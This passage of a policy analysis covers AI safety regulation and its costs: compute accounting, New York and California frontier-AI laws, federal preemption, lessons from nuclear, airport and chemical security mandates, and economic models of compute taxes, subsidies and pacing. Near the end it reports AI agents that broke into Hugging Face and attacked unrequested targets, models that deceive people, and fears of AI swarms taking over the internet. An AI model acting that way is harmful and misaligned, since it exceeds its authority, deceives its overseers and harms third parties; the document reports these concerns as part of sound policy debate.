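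Developers can also keep the official count of compute low. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of training a stronger model whose answers V3 learned from. New York counts the original training run and later adjustments to the same model, but its definition doesn't mention the compute used for such a "teacher" model.

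Casper and colleagues want regulators to count all the compute behind a model except work done only to reduce risks to society. If safety training counted, a company just below the threshold would have a reason to skip it. New York has no such exemption, though the problem affects only companies very close to the threshold. Developers might label ordinary training as safety work to use the exemption, so Casper and colleagues would also require itemised accounts that auditors can check.

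Foreign companies must also comply. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model there, and New York's apply to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating in the state. But the rules can be hard to enforce abroad. A Chinese developer with no office or assets in Europe could ignore a fine, and if it has published a model's weights, regulators cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

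If the law covers only three of the four firms in the example, those three each lose about 10 per cent of their profit compared with a market without safeguards, while the fourth gains 16 per cent. The price rises by 1.2, so customers pay 60 per cent of the extra unit cost at the firms that comply. Partial coverage is worse for careful companies than a law that covers every firm, but much better than adopting safeguards alone. If the fourth firm sells an open model, it may gain less than 16 per cent, since many customers prefer closed models even at much higher prices.

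European customers may get less value from AI services if developers release models there later. If a new model appeared every three months, each 10 per cent more useful than the last, and Europeans always got it a month late, they would be one model behind for a third of the time and lose about 3 per cent of the service's value. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. But its main concern was data protection, and the AI Act's duties for such models had not yet begun. American rules have also cut off Europeans' access to models. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

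### Objections, and the fight over state laws

The AI industry's broadest complaint is that different laws in different places create more work without adding protection. The White House agrees. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 his administration proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws.

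None of these measures is a statute. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, the head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. At the end of November 2026 Congress had not overridden those laws, so SB 53 remained in force and the RAISE Act was still due to take effect in January.

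Congress may still change this. The leading proposal comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, whose June draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan called instead for a "floor" that would let states keep stricter rules. That version's chances improve in January, when Democrats take control of the House.

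A uniform federal law would spread the cost more evenly than two state laws, because it would also cover developers with no business in California or New York. But few large AI companies could avoid both states. The two laws already require the same frameworks, and New York can accept incident reports that follow an equivalent federal standard, so the duplication for frontier developers is modest. It could grow if other states wrote their own versions.

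Companies also object to vague duties. Meta refused to sign the European Code in 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that can't tell what "appropriate" resources are may spend too much on lawyers or hold back a product. A fixed number, such as a minimum share of compute, would be clearer, but it is easier to game and can quickly go out of date. New York's amendments reduce uncertainty in another way, by letting companies write the rules they will have to follow.

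That approach is in some tension with the argument that these laws burden innovation. The New York legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Those developers had therefore already chosen to bear most of the cost of the paperwork. The new burden falls mainly on companies that had published little, and one purpose of the law is to make them catch up.

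Companies also worry about exposing trade secrets and security weaknesses. New York lets them black out such details if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. These redactions protect legitimate secrets but make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company is following its plan. Europe has a similar problem, according to an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, because the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The letter calls for the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results itself.

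### Holding a company to its own plan

There seems to be no clear public case so far of a law stopping a frontier developer from dropping a safety measure. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause.

The RAISE Act would not have prevented it either. A company must follow its framework, but it can rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published its reasons voluntarily. A company can also put expensive promises in a separate voluntary policy, and breaking that policy would not in itself breach the duty to follow the framework the law requires.

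Under such a law, a company can't legally leave a promise in its framework and secretly ignore it. That would have mattered at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, when leaders privately refused chips to the Superalignment team. If the compute pledge had been part of a binding framework, the company would have had to deliver the chips or publicly change the promise. It could still have chosen to change the promise, though this would have caused some embarrassment and perhaps a few resignations.

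The same duty may push companies to make vague promises, such as Anthropic's promise to "strongly consider" a pause. OpenAI could also still use its clause about careless rivals, because a company that lowers its safeguards under the conditions in its own framework is following that framework.

European law may be stronger, since the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk even if the company's framework allows it. In late November 2026, the Commission was still asking questions. It also depends on hearing about problems. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The AI Office now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

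Laws may have an effect that is hard to see. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have kept their basic classifiers and security, perhaps partly because they fear regulators. But these measures are cheap, so the companies might have kept them anyway. Better evidence would be a case where a developer wanted to drop an expensive safeguard but kept it because the Commission objected.

Governments can weaken safety laws, just as companies can weaken their own policies. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC complained that the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. A company that wants to drop a legal safeguard must first persuade a legislature, which takes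 longer than changing its own policy, but its rivals have the same reason to help.

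## Nuclear plants, airports and chemical plants: who paid for security there

AI safety laws are too new to show whether safeguards last for decades, but the United States began regulating security at nuclear plants, airports and chemical plants much earlier. Nuclear plant owners and their electricity customers paid for security at the plants, passengers and taxpayers paid for it at airports, and chemical companies paid for their own. The chemical plant rules lapsed in July 2023, which left owners free to decide which security measures to keep.

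### Guards, gates and the regulator's bill

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, sent plants a series of advisories after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 25 February 2002 it added to these and made them binding orders (NRC 2003). The orders tightened access to the sites and called for closer coordination with police and the military. They took effect immediately. Owners had 20 days to submit a schedule for full compliance, or to explain in writing why they could not meet a requirement or thought it unnecessary (NRC 2002).

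Three more orders followed in April 2003. One required plants to be able to defeat a larger and more capable attacking force. SecurityInfoWatch reported that all 103 reactors, at 64 sites, met the October 2004 deadline.

There seems to be no public total for the cost of these orders. The specific measures are secret, and the NRC's *Security Orders* page leaves them out. The best public figure is for a later rule, from 2009, which made similar requirements general and added several new ones, according to Congress's audit office (GAO 2009). The NRC estimated that this rule would cost all the sites together $115.71 million at the start and $38.65 million a year afterwards, or about $1.8 million per site and then $600,000 a year. American reactors generate roughly 800 million megawatt-hours a year, so the yearly cost came to about 5 cents per megawatt-hour of electricity, which usually sells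 for tens of dollars.

The estimate covers only what the rule added to the earlier orders, so it leaves out much of the post-2001 expense. It also leaves out the part of the burden that guards bore by working longer hours until the NRC limited them. The NRC noted in 2003 that guards' hours had increased substantially since the attacks.

Licence holders also pay for nearly all of the budget of their regulator, the NRC, through hourly charges for inspections and an annual fee of around $5 million per reactor. In one of its fee rules, the NRC says it charges every reactor the same annual fee because the general cost of regulating them differs little. But smaller reactors pay more per unit of electricity. For a 600-megawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time, $5 million is about $1.06 per megawatt-hour, twice as much as for a 1,200-megawatt reactor that runs as often.

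Several companies strongly objected to paying the NRC's security costs through these fees. In 2005 Congress partly agreed and shifted the cost of the agency's general homeland security work to taxpayers, though plants still pay for their own security inspections.

### Plants that could bill their customers

Some American reactors belong to utilities whose prices a state commission sets. The commission normally lets the utility charge customers for reasonable costs, plus a return on its investment. Other reactors, called merchant plants, sell electricity at market prices.

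Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor has to hire 50 more guards at $100,000 each. It produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so the guards add about 63 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour. At a regulated utility, shareholders pay for the guards until the commission next reviews prices, and then customers do. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay at most 57 cents more a month.

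A merchant plant can't easily pass on the cost of its guards, even though every other reactor has to hire them too. The most expensive plant needed to meet demand usually sets the market price, and in much of America that plant burns gas. Gas plants don't have to hire the guards, so the price doesn't rise to cover them. If the reactor sells at $40 per megawatt-hour and its other costs are $35, paying the guards takes 13 per cent of its profit.

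If this difference decided how much security a plant had, merchant plants should have been worse protected. No public study seems to compare guard numbers or spending at the two kinds of plant, and secrecy makes one difficult. The nearest evidence is a 2014 study of safety by the economist Catherine Hausman. It compared safety records before and after utilities sold about half of America's reactors to merchant companies, in the years around 2000, and found that safety did not deteriorate and improved on some measures. A merchant owner loses a great deal of revenue when an accident shuts its reactor, so it has a reason to spend on safety even without captive customers to bill. This incentive is weaker for protection against terrorism, because a plant with weak defences can run profitably for decades if nobody attacks.

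Results from before 2001 are also evidence that having captive customers isn't enough to ensure good security. In the 1990s the NRC tested plants with mock attacks. By 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 had failed to stop the attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, adds that the owners had strengthened their defences before the tests. Sales to merchant companies had barely begun, so almost all of these plants belonged to utilities with regulated prices. The utilities could have asked to bill customers for better security, but nearly half of the tested plants had too little.

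Some owners of merchant plants responded to costs by closing them. Cheap gas pushed down electricity prices in the 2010s, and the owners of Kewaunee in Wisconsin and Vermont Yankee shut them down in 2013 and 2014. Security was only one of many expenses at these plants, but since an owner could not legally run a reactor without guards, it had to pay the whole cost or leave the market. New York, Illinois and some other states then subsidised merchant reactors to keep them open, and customers paid for the subsidies through their electricity bills.

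### Mock attacks

Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists who has criticised the NRC for decades, describes a long fight over who should run the mock attacks. The industry, embarrassed by the results, pressed the NRC to end the programme, and the NRC ended it in the summer of 1998. The former Navy SEAL who led the tests objected and his colleagues told the press. The NRC then brought the programme back.

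Plant owners then proposed to run the exercises themselves while the NRC watched. At the time, the NRC supplied the attackers and chose the scenarios, with help from former special forces soldiers. An owner that chooses its own attackers can make the test easier and avoid the expense of failing it. The NRC was about to accept the proposal when the September 2001 attacks made it politically impossible. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to run exercises at every plant once every three years.

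Plants performed much better under this law. Lyman reports that 5 to 10 per cent now fail the tests each year, compared with 47 per cent in the 1990s, though the tests may not be strictly comparable. Owners paid for most of the extra protection and disliked the cost, but a legal requirement with an outside test kept this expensive safeguard in place for about two decades.

The NRC is now scaling back its oversight. In April 2026 its commissioners decided that by 2028 plants will conduct the exercises themselves while the NRC observes. The agency has also cut resources for some routine security inspections by more than half, according to Lyman, who considers the April decision legally dubious. The failure rate fell while the NRC was choosing the attackers. That is one argument for a lighter test, but it is little evidence of how plants will perform when they choose their own.

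This history also complicates the case for making companies pay for their regulator, as New York plans to do with AI developers. Fees protect an agency from ordinary budget cuts, but they also give companies a financial reason to lobby for fewer inspections. The NRC charges such fees, and it still reduced its oversight once the government and the NRC's commissioners wanted to.

### A fee on every airline ticket

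Before September 2001, airlines hired private companies to screen passengers. The airlines competed on price and had little reason to pay for more than the minimum. Congress then created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), whose own officers took over the screening, and divided the cost three ways.

Passengers paid $2.50 per flight, up to $5 for a one-way trip. Airlines paid a separate charge based on what they had spent on screening in 2000, and taxpayers covered the rest. The airlines' charge brought in much less than Congress expected. Industry representatives had estimated screening costs at about $1 billion a year, but airlines reported little more than $300 million once their charge depended on the amount they reported. A government that charged AI developers based on their past security spending would face the same problem, since most developers don't publish what they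 spend.

In December 2013 Congress passed a budget deal that abolished the airlines' charge and raised the passenger fee to $5.60 for each one-way trip. Both changes took effect during 2014. Airlines collect the fee with the fare, but that doesn't show whether they or their passengers ultimately bear it. The fee is less than 3 per cent of a $200 ticket, so its effect is hard to separate from the constant changes in fares.

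A better clue comes from the summer of 2011, when several other federal ticket taxes lapsed for about two weeks. Most large airlines raised their fares by roughly the amount of the taxes, so passengers paid about the same as before and the airlines kept the money that would have gone to the government. This suggests that airlines bear much of a ticket tax in the short run. That fits the theory of pass-through, because an airline can hardly change how many seats it offers within two weeks. Over several years it can drop unprofitable flights, which raises fares and moves more of the burden to passengers.

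Congress also uses part of the fee to reduce the federal deficit. The same 2013 budget deal set aside more than $1 billion a year for this, and later laws extended the arrangement. In 2019 the fee raised about $4.3 billion, of which $1.36 billion, nearly a third, went to deficit reduction. That left roughly $2.9 billion for the TSA, whose budget was about $8 billion, so taxpayers covered more than 60 per cent of the budget.

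Screening continued despite the diversion because the government had to provide it either way. It also continued in April 2020, when the pandemic cut passenger numbers by about 95 per cent and almost eliminated the fee revenue. A private company that funded a safeguard by charging each customer would have been under great pressure to cut the safeguard. But public funding can also be interrupted. During the government shutdown of January 2019, screeners worked without pay, and on one day a tenth of them did not come in.

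### When the chemical rules lapsed

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), meant to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them on people nearby. About 45,000 sites had to report what they held, and the department judged some 3,200 of them high-risk. Each high-risk site wrote a security plan to meet 18 performance standards, covering areas such as fencing, access control and computer security. Inspectors came about every two years.

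Companies paid for their own guards, fences and alarms, while taxpayers paid for the inspectors and for checking workers' and visitors' names against the government's terrorist watchlist.

The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme in 2023. Rand Paul, a Republican senator, blocked the bill two days before the programme's authority expired on 28 July (Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023)). Paul predicted that little would happen, asking, "You think they're going to run out and tear down their fence" (Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*). He also argued that companies would keep their security out of self-interest, and that such rules favour big businesses by keeping new ones out of the market (PBS's *Watch House hearing on threats to the homeland with DHS Secretary Mayorkas*).

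Paul has a point about fences, since a company has already paid for them and removing them would cost money. But guards and the people who watch the cameras cost as much in the tenth year as in the first. If a mandate ends, the owner saves money by cutting these staff, while the equipment stays until it wears out.

The evidence on what companies did is thin, but it points in this direction. A year after the lapse, Murray (2024), in *State of Chemical Security*, listed the effects on industry as seen by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had run the programme. They included cuts in security staff, discontinued security measures, more chemicals stored at unsecured sites, and less reporting of incidents. She gave no numbers, and her agency wanted the programme back.

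Murray estimated that around 577 sites might have a security gap that the missing inspections would have caught. CISA would have carried out about 1,650 inspections that year, and 35 per cent of past inspections had found at least one security problem. Her estimate covers ordinary faults left unrepaired and would be the same if every owner had kept its security plan unchanged, so it does not show that companies deliberately cut back.

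The American Chemistry Council, a trade group, surveyed 79 companies in January 2024, including 62 that the rules had covered. Its *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism* (2024) reports that 96 per cent supported bringing the programme back, and that companies expected to consider changes to their security measures and investment if the lapse continued. The second finding needs some caution because it helped the council's campaign for renewal, and companies that consider changes may not make them.

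Companies wanted a regulator to inspect them, and 92 per cent said the inspections had helped them design or improve their security plans. Some said private consultants were too expensive. Over half opposed leaving regulation to individual states, which could have given them several sets of rules to follow. A federal rule also makes a company's competitors pay for guards, just as a law requiring AI safeguards helps a developer that already has them.

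The watchlist checks are the clearest loss. During the programme, CISA checked roughly 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the list. It spent about $500,000 a year for eight years, or around $8 per person and $300,000 per match. Companies that want to keep checking their staff can't pay to do it themselves, because only the government has the list. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, recommended finding a way to offer voluntary checks. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation, having lost the legal framework for the checks.

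Taxpayers had also been paying for ChemLock, a voluntary replacement that gives any chemical site free advice and assessments. It shrank when the government cut CISA's staff. CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025, and the agency stopped most of its site visits. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call.

CISA has never assessed how the lapse affected security. It can no longer require companies to report, and GAO found that the old inspection data were no longer in a usable form. When the mandate ended, the government lost the means to find out whether it had mattered, so three years later nobody can say with confidence whether Paul was right. If an AI law that required incident reports lapsed, the public would have the same difficulty judging its effect.

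### RAND's four options for AI

RAND studied some of these cases to find out how the American government could improve security at AI developers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reviews seven sets of American security rules, by RAND's count, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electric grid, health records and payment cards. It also draws on earlier research and interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

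They found that such a system needs four things: a body with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, independent checks, and penalties or rewards. Systems that lack one of these tend to have more gaps in security. The electricity industry had voluntary standards for years, and some companies did not fully follow them. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005. The Defense Department let its contractors certify their own computer security, and a 2019 audit of a sample of contractors found that some lacked basic protections such as a second login check. Health regulators had 30 per cent fewer investigators in 2023 than in 2010, although complaints had risen substantially.

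These findings are more about compliance than security outcomes. Mitch and colleagues say there is too little public data on how secure the regulated companies are to show which approach works best. They also spoke to few current employees of AI developers.

The four options differ mainly in how many developers they cover and how much they require. RAND rates the burden on industry but doesn't examine whether it is passed on to customers or taxpayers, so the last column of the table is an inference from the theory of who bears a cost.

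| Option | Developers covered | Security expected | Burden on industry | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards the government enforces | All with high-risk models | High | High | Shareholders first, then customers |
| Approval for federal use | Those that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Taxpayers, through contract prices |
| Certification by an industry body | Those that join | Medium to low | Low | Members' shareholders |
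| Self-regulation with government help | Those that choose to act | Low | Low | Shareholders of careful companies, and taxpayers |

Under the first option, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department to sort models into risk tiers by training compute, inspect developers and run its own test attacks. The institute could also suspend a company's operations. This option is the closest to nuclear regulation. RAND considers it the best able to protect against foreign states, but it is likely to cost the industry the most.

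The second option would extend an existing programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. A company that found the requirements too heavy could give up government business, so the government could not demand too much. Approvals could also be slow, and delays in the existing programme have already led some agencies to use unapproved services.

An industry body could write rules that fit the way developers work, and companies might take the rules more seriously if they helped write them. But a company that refused to join would lose only some reputation. The payment card industry set common standards without a law after widespread fraud. Card fraud hurts the industry itself, though, while most of the harm from a stolen AI model would fall on other people.

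Under the last option, the government would share intelligence, help set standards, and let developers use its hackers and staff vetting. Chemical companies valued this kind of help, but it can easily disappear. CISA's advice depended on a few hundred public employees, most of whom were gone within a year.

RAND suggests strict rules if policymakers think AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter ones if they don't. It warns that strict rules could burden small developers or help foreign rivals.

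### How AI differs

Foreign rivals are a much smaller problem for nuclear plants and airlines than for AI developers. Nobody can open a reactor in America without a licence, and overseas reactors can't supply American households. American law also bars foreign airlines from carrying passengers between two American cities, so domestic travellers can't avoid the $5.60 security fee by choosing a foreign airline that skips the screening. But a customer who dislikes an American AI developer's safeguards can immediately download an open Chinese model.

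AI developers are therefore more like the merchant reactors. If open models from abroad limit what American developers can charge, a law that binds only American developers raises their costs more than their prices. Many customers have been willing to pay far more for closed models, so the leading developers have more room to cover such costs than a merchant reactor does, but that room could shrink as open models improve.

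Demand for electricity is also steadier than demand for AI. A state commission can estimate next year's sales within a few per cent and work out how much to add to each bill for guards. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew more slowly than investors had hoped. When revenue can double in a quarter, a security budget that looks generous in January may be small by December. Growth also makes delay more expensive, since a developer that stops to build a secure site gives up new customers as well as existing sales. Air travel is less steady than electricity, but the government paid the screeners when travel collapsed in 2020.

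The threat also changes faster in AI than in the chemical industry. The danger from chlorine is the same now as it was in 2007. Even so, Mitch and colleagues cite a review which found that the government had not updated its computer security guidance for chemical sites in more than a decade, and that some companies thought it no longer applied to them. AI developers release new models every few months, and Anthropic changed the safeguards on Fable several times in its first summer. A rule that required particular measures from AI companies could be out of date before it took effect.

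The NRC issued binding orders within six months of the September 2001 attacks, although its general security rule took more than seven years. It could act quickly because it could change existing licences, its inspectors already knew the plants, and there were only 64 sites. There are even fewer frontier AI companies, which RAND sees as an advantage, but no American agency has comparable power over them.

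Chemical companies are the closest match to AI developers in one respect, since they sell in world markets and compete with imports from countries with different rules. Theirs is also the only one of the three industries where the security mandate ended completely, and the one where the government knows the least about what happened next.

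## Proposals to tax, subsidise or reserve computing power for safety

Some economists have studied how a government could influence AI safety by changing the price of compute or limiting how developers divide it between safety and other work. This approach is less direct than the security rules that nuclear and chemical plants had to meet. Every frontier developer needs compute, and regulators can count it more easily than most other inputs. But the same chip can run a safety experiment or train a more dangerous model, so changing the price of chips affects both.

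### A tax on all compute

Jensen and colleagues model developers racing for a single prize. Each developer buys compute and splits it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. In the main version of the model, each developer may independently cause a disaster, which destroys the prize and harms all the developers.

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids a disaster. A safety of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80 per cent chance. Two equations connect safety to compute:

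performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α / performance^θ

A and B measure productivity, while α and β measure how strongly the results respond to more compute. The number θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

A tax on compute leads developers to buy less of it for both safety and performance. Less safety compute makes a disaster more likely, while less performance compute makes one less likely if θ is positive. For identical developers, the tax increases safety only if θ × β is greater than α, meaning that an extra 1 per cent of performance compute harms safety more than an extra 1 per cent of safety compute helps it. The paper's introduction states this condition the other way round, but its equations and results support this version.

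Suppose α and β are both 0.5, a developer starts with four-to-one odds of avoiding a disaster (an 80 per cent chance), and a tax makes it halve both kinds of compute. If θ is 2, the odds improve to 5.7 to one, or 85 per cent. If θ is 0.5, they worsen to 3.4 to one, or 77 per cent. A tax therefore makes a disaster more likely if more capable systems are only slightly harder to make safe. Nobody seems to have measured θ for frontier models, so it is hard to say which case applies.

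Jensen and colleagues don't include customers in their model. Under the theory of pass-through, customers would probably pay most of the tax on chips used to answer their questions, while investors would at first bear the tax on chips used to train new models. The government could spend the proceeds on safety research, but developers abroad would not pay the tax unless their own governments introduced a similar one.

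### Subsidies for one developer

A government could also subsidise compute for a single developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. Rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer stops worrying about performance and spends its cheap compute on safety. Taxpayers would be paying to create a near-monopoly. The result depends on the developer caring only about winning. A developer that earns more from a more capable model, even without competition, may keep spending on performance.

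Smaller subsidies can reduce safety, even when they go to the more careful firm. Suppose firm A expects to lose twice as much from a disaster as firm B does, and the government halves the price A pays for compute. A buys more compute for both safety and performance and pulls ahead. B then moves compute from safety to performance to keep up. If A's chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 95 to 97 per cent while B's falls from 90 to 85, the chance that neither causes a disaster falls from about 86 to 82 per cent.

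In some of the examples Jensen and colleagues calculate, the government would do better to subsidise B. B gets ahead and feels less pressure to cut corners, while A, which fears a disaster more, doesn't cut its safety spending as much in response. In others, particularly when θ is high, subsidising A is better.

The case for subsidising the careful firm is stronger if being careful means believing that safety is difficult, and if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Subsidising the careful firm is then better when the two firms' beliefs are far apart, but not reliably better when they are close. The leading developers have fairly similar safety policies, so a government might well be choosing between firms that differ only a little.

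*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some support for the idea that firms cut corners when they fall behind. In a simplified game, human players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. A company with a legal department and a board may behave differently.

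The theory also has limits. Jensen and colleagues solved their model for many combinations of numbers rather than proving their results in general. Developers in the model choose only once, know everything about each other and value safety only because a disaster would cost them money. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that cared purely about safety would respond differently. They also suggest studying compute discounts for developers that commit to a certain level of safety. This condition could prevent the subsidy from financing a faster race, but somebody would have to check the commitment.

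### Safety that business customers pay for

Businesses that build on an AI model have their own reasons to want it safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. This would damage the agencies' reputations but not that of the company that supplies the model.

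In Tsoy's model, a single provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains separately with each firm over a fee. The firms can then pay for more safety training on their own data, and they compete for customers. The provider's training helps every firm at once, but it suits each firm less well than training on the firm's own data. Firms do less safety training when the provider does more, but overall safety doesn't fall.

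Suppose the provider could do safety training that would save ten firms $10 million each on their own safety work. The training is worth doing if it costs less than the total saving of $100 million. But the provider has already paid for it when bargaining over fees starts, and a firm that saves $10 million won't agree to pay the full $10 million in higher fees. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider gets at most $50 million, so it won't do training that costs $60 million, even though the firms would gain from paying for it together.

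How much the provider gets also depends on the type of fee. Under what Tsoy calls a subscription, a firm pays the running cost of each token it uses plus a fixed sum. Under a per-token fee, the provider earns a margin on every token, which raises the firm's cost of serving each customer and makes it lose sales to rivals. With ten firms selling very similar products (a substitutability of 0.9 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each extra dollar in per-token fees reduces a firm's profit by about $1.66. The firm therefore resists such fees more strongly, and the provider gets only about $30 million of the $100 million.

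| Cost of the training | Provider's gain with a subscription | Provider's gain with per-token fees | Does the provider do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $50 million | $30 million | Yes, with either fee |
| $40 million | $50 million | $30 million | Only with a subscription |
| $60 million | $50 million | $30 million | No |

Frontier developers usually charge businesses per token, so by this logic they have less reason to invest in safety than they would with fixed fees. Competition between providers probably weakens that incentive further. Tsoy's model has a single provider, which spends less on safety when it has less bargaining power. A travel agency that can switch from Anthropic to Google has more bargaining power than one with no alternative, which leaves its provider with less.

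The firms, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. A travel agency that prevents accidents lowers its own costs and can take customers from its rivals. If all the agencies do the same, competition forces them to pass most of the saving on to travellers.

Tsoy also compares several policies:

- A minimum safety level for the firms' products raises spending if it is higher than what they already provide. The firms pay, and if the rule is too strict they may stop using the AI model.
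- A minimum for the provider can save money overall, because the provider does once what ten firms would otherwise do separately. If it is too strict, the provider may leave the market.
- Higher fines for accidents raise safety spending but reduce profits, which might slow the adoption of AI.
- Subsidies raise both safety and profits, at taxpayers' expense. They work best when they go to the firms if the firms are doing safety work of their own, and to the provider if it does all the work.

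These results assume perfect enforcement. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk and models smaller, frequent errors that become rarer with more training data. An engineered pandemic would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the travel agency or its AI provider, so neither company could recover the cost of preventing it through higher fees. Tsoy's welfare measure also leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers.

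### Calls to slow down

Proposals aimed at catastrophic risk go further by limiting how much compute developers use to make their models more capable. In August 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a group known for its AI forecasts, published tentative proposals in *How to pace the US frontier*.

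One proposal would require developers to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capability research. Developers would have to publish the results of the safety research. The safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent and rise if it worked well. Because it is a share of all compute, it would grow with the company, unlike OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

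The AI Futures Project also suggests that a government could temporarily stop companies from improving their models, or let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research. In the long run it prefers a limit on risk, for example 1 per cent a month, with independent assessors judging each company. But it worries that a government could use subjective judgements to punish a company it dislikes. Compute shares are harder to abuse because they apply equally to every company, which is an advantage after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

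*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved like a fanatical group, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

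Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer admits independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, as Anthropic has promised to do.
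2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with government support where competition law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He added principles for legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The think tank IFP proposes giving companies incentives to move compute and staff into serving customers or making further research safer, but only if automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk.

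### Taking chips from customers or from research

Any extra compute for safety research has to come from serving customers or from capability research. Gan compares these two sources in a model of a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the period lasts 18 months. The developer puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research, 5 per cent into safety and 45 per cent into serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

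In this model, a capable AI system poses a danger every month it is in use, and each step to a more capable system adds further danger, however slowly the developer takes it. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger.

A regulator then tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose at most 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff. The second limit, which Gan calls the service budget, equals about two months of services.

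The regulator can use the whole budget by moving compute from customers to safety. Gan assumes that the value of services is proportional to the square root of the compute used to provide them, so cutting the customers' share from 45 to 35.2 per cent reduces that value to √(35.2/45), or 88.5 per cent, of its original level. Safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 per cent.

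Spending more of the safety compute early reduces the risk to 51.0 per cent at the same loss to customers. Safety's share of all compute starts above a third and returns to 5 per cent once capability is halfway to the endpoint. Safety knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the danger still to come, and customers give up less at that stage because compute is scarcer and the AI models are weaker. Progress accelerates so much that the halfway point comes after about 15 of the 18 months, so "early" is slightly misleading.

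Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research delays the end of the takeoff by about 0.11 months, or three days. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. On balance, a point taken from research reduces danger 25 per cent more than a point taken from customers.

Customers also lose from the delay because they wait longer for better models and, possibly, for more compute. When the takeoff ends, capability research no longer needs its half of the chips, so customers could receive up to 95 per cent of all compute. The table converts Gan's results into percentage points of risk and shows the effect of one more percentage point for safety, starting from the plan that reduces risk to 57.7 per cent.

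| Where the compute comes from | Fall in risk | Services lost | Fall in risk per 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.4 points | 1.3% | 1.1 points |
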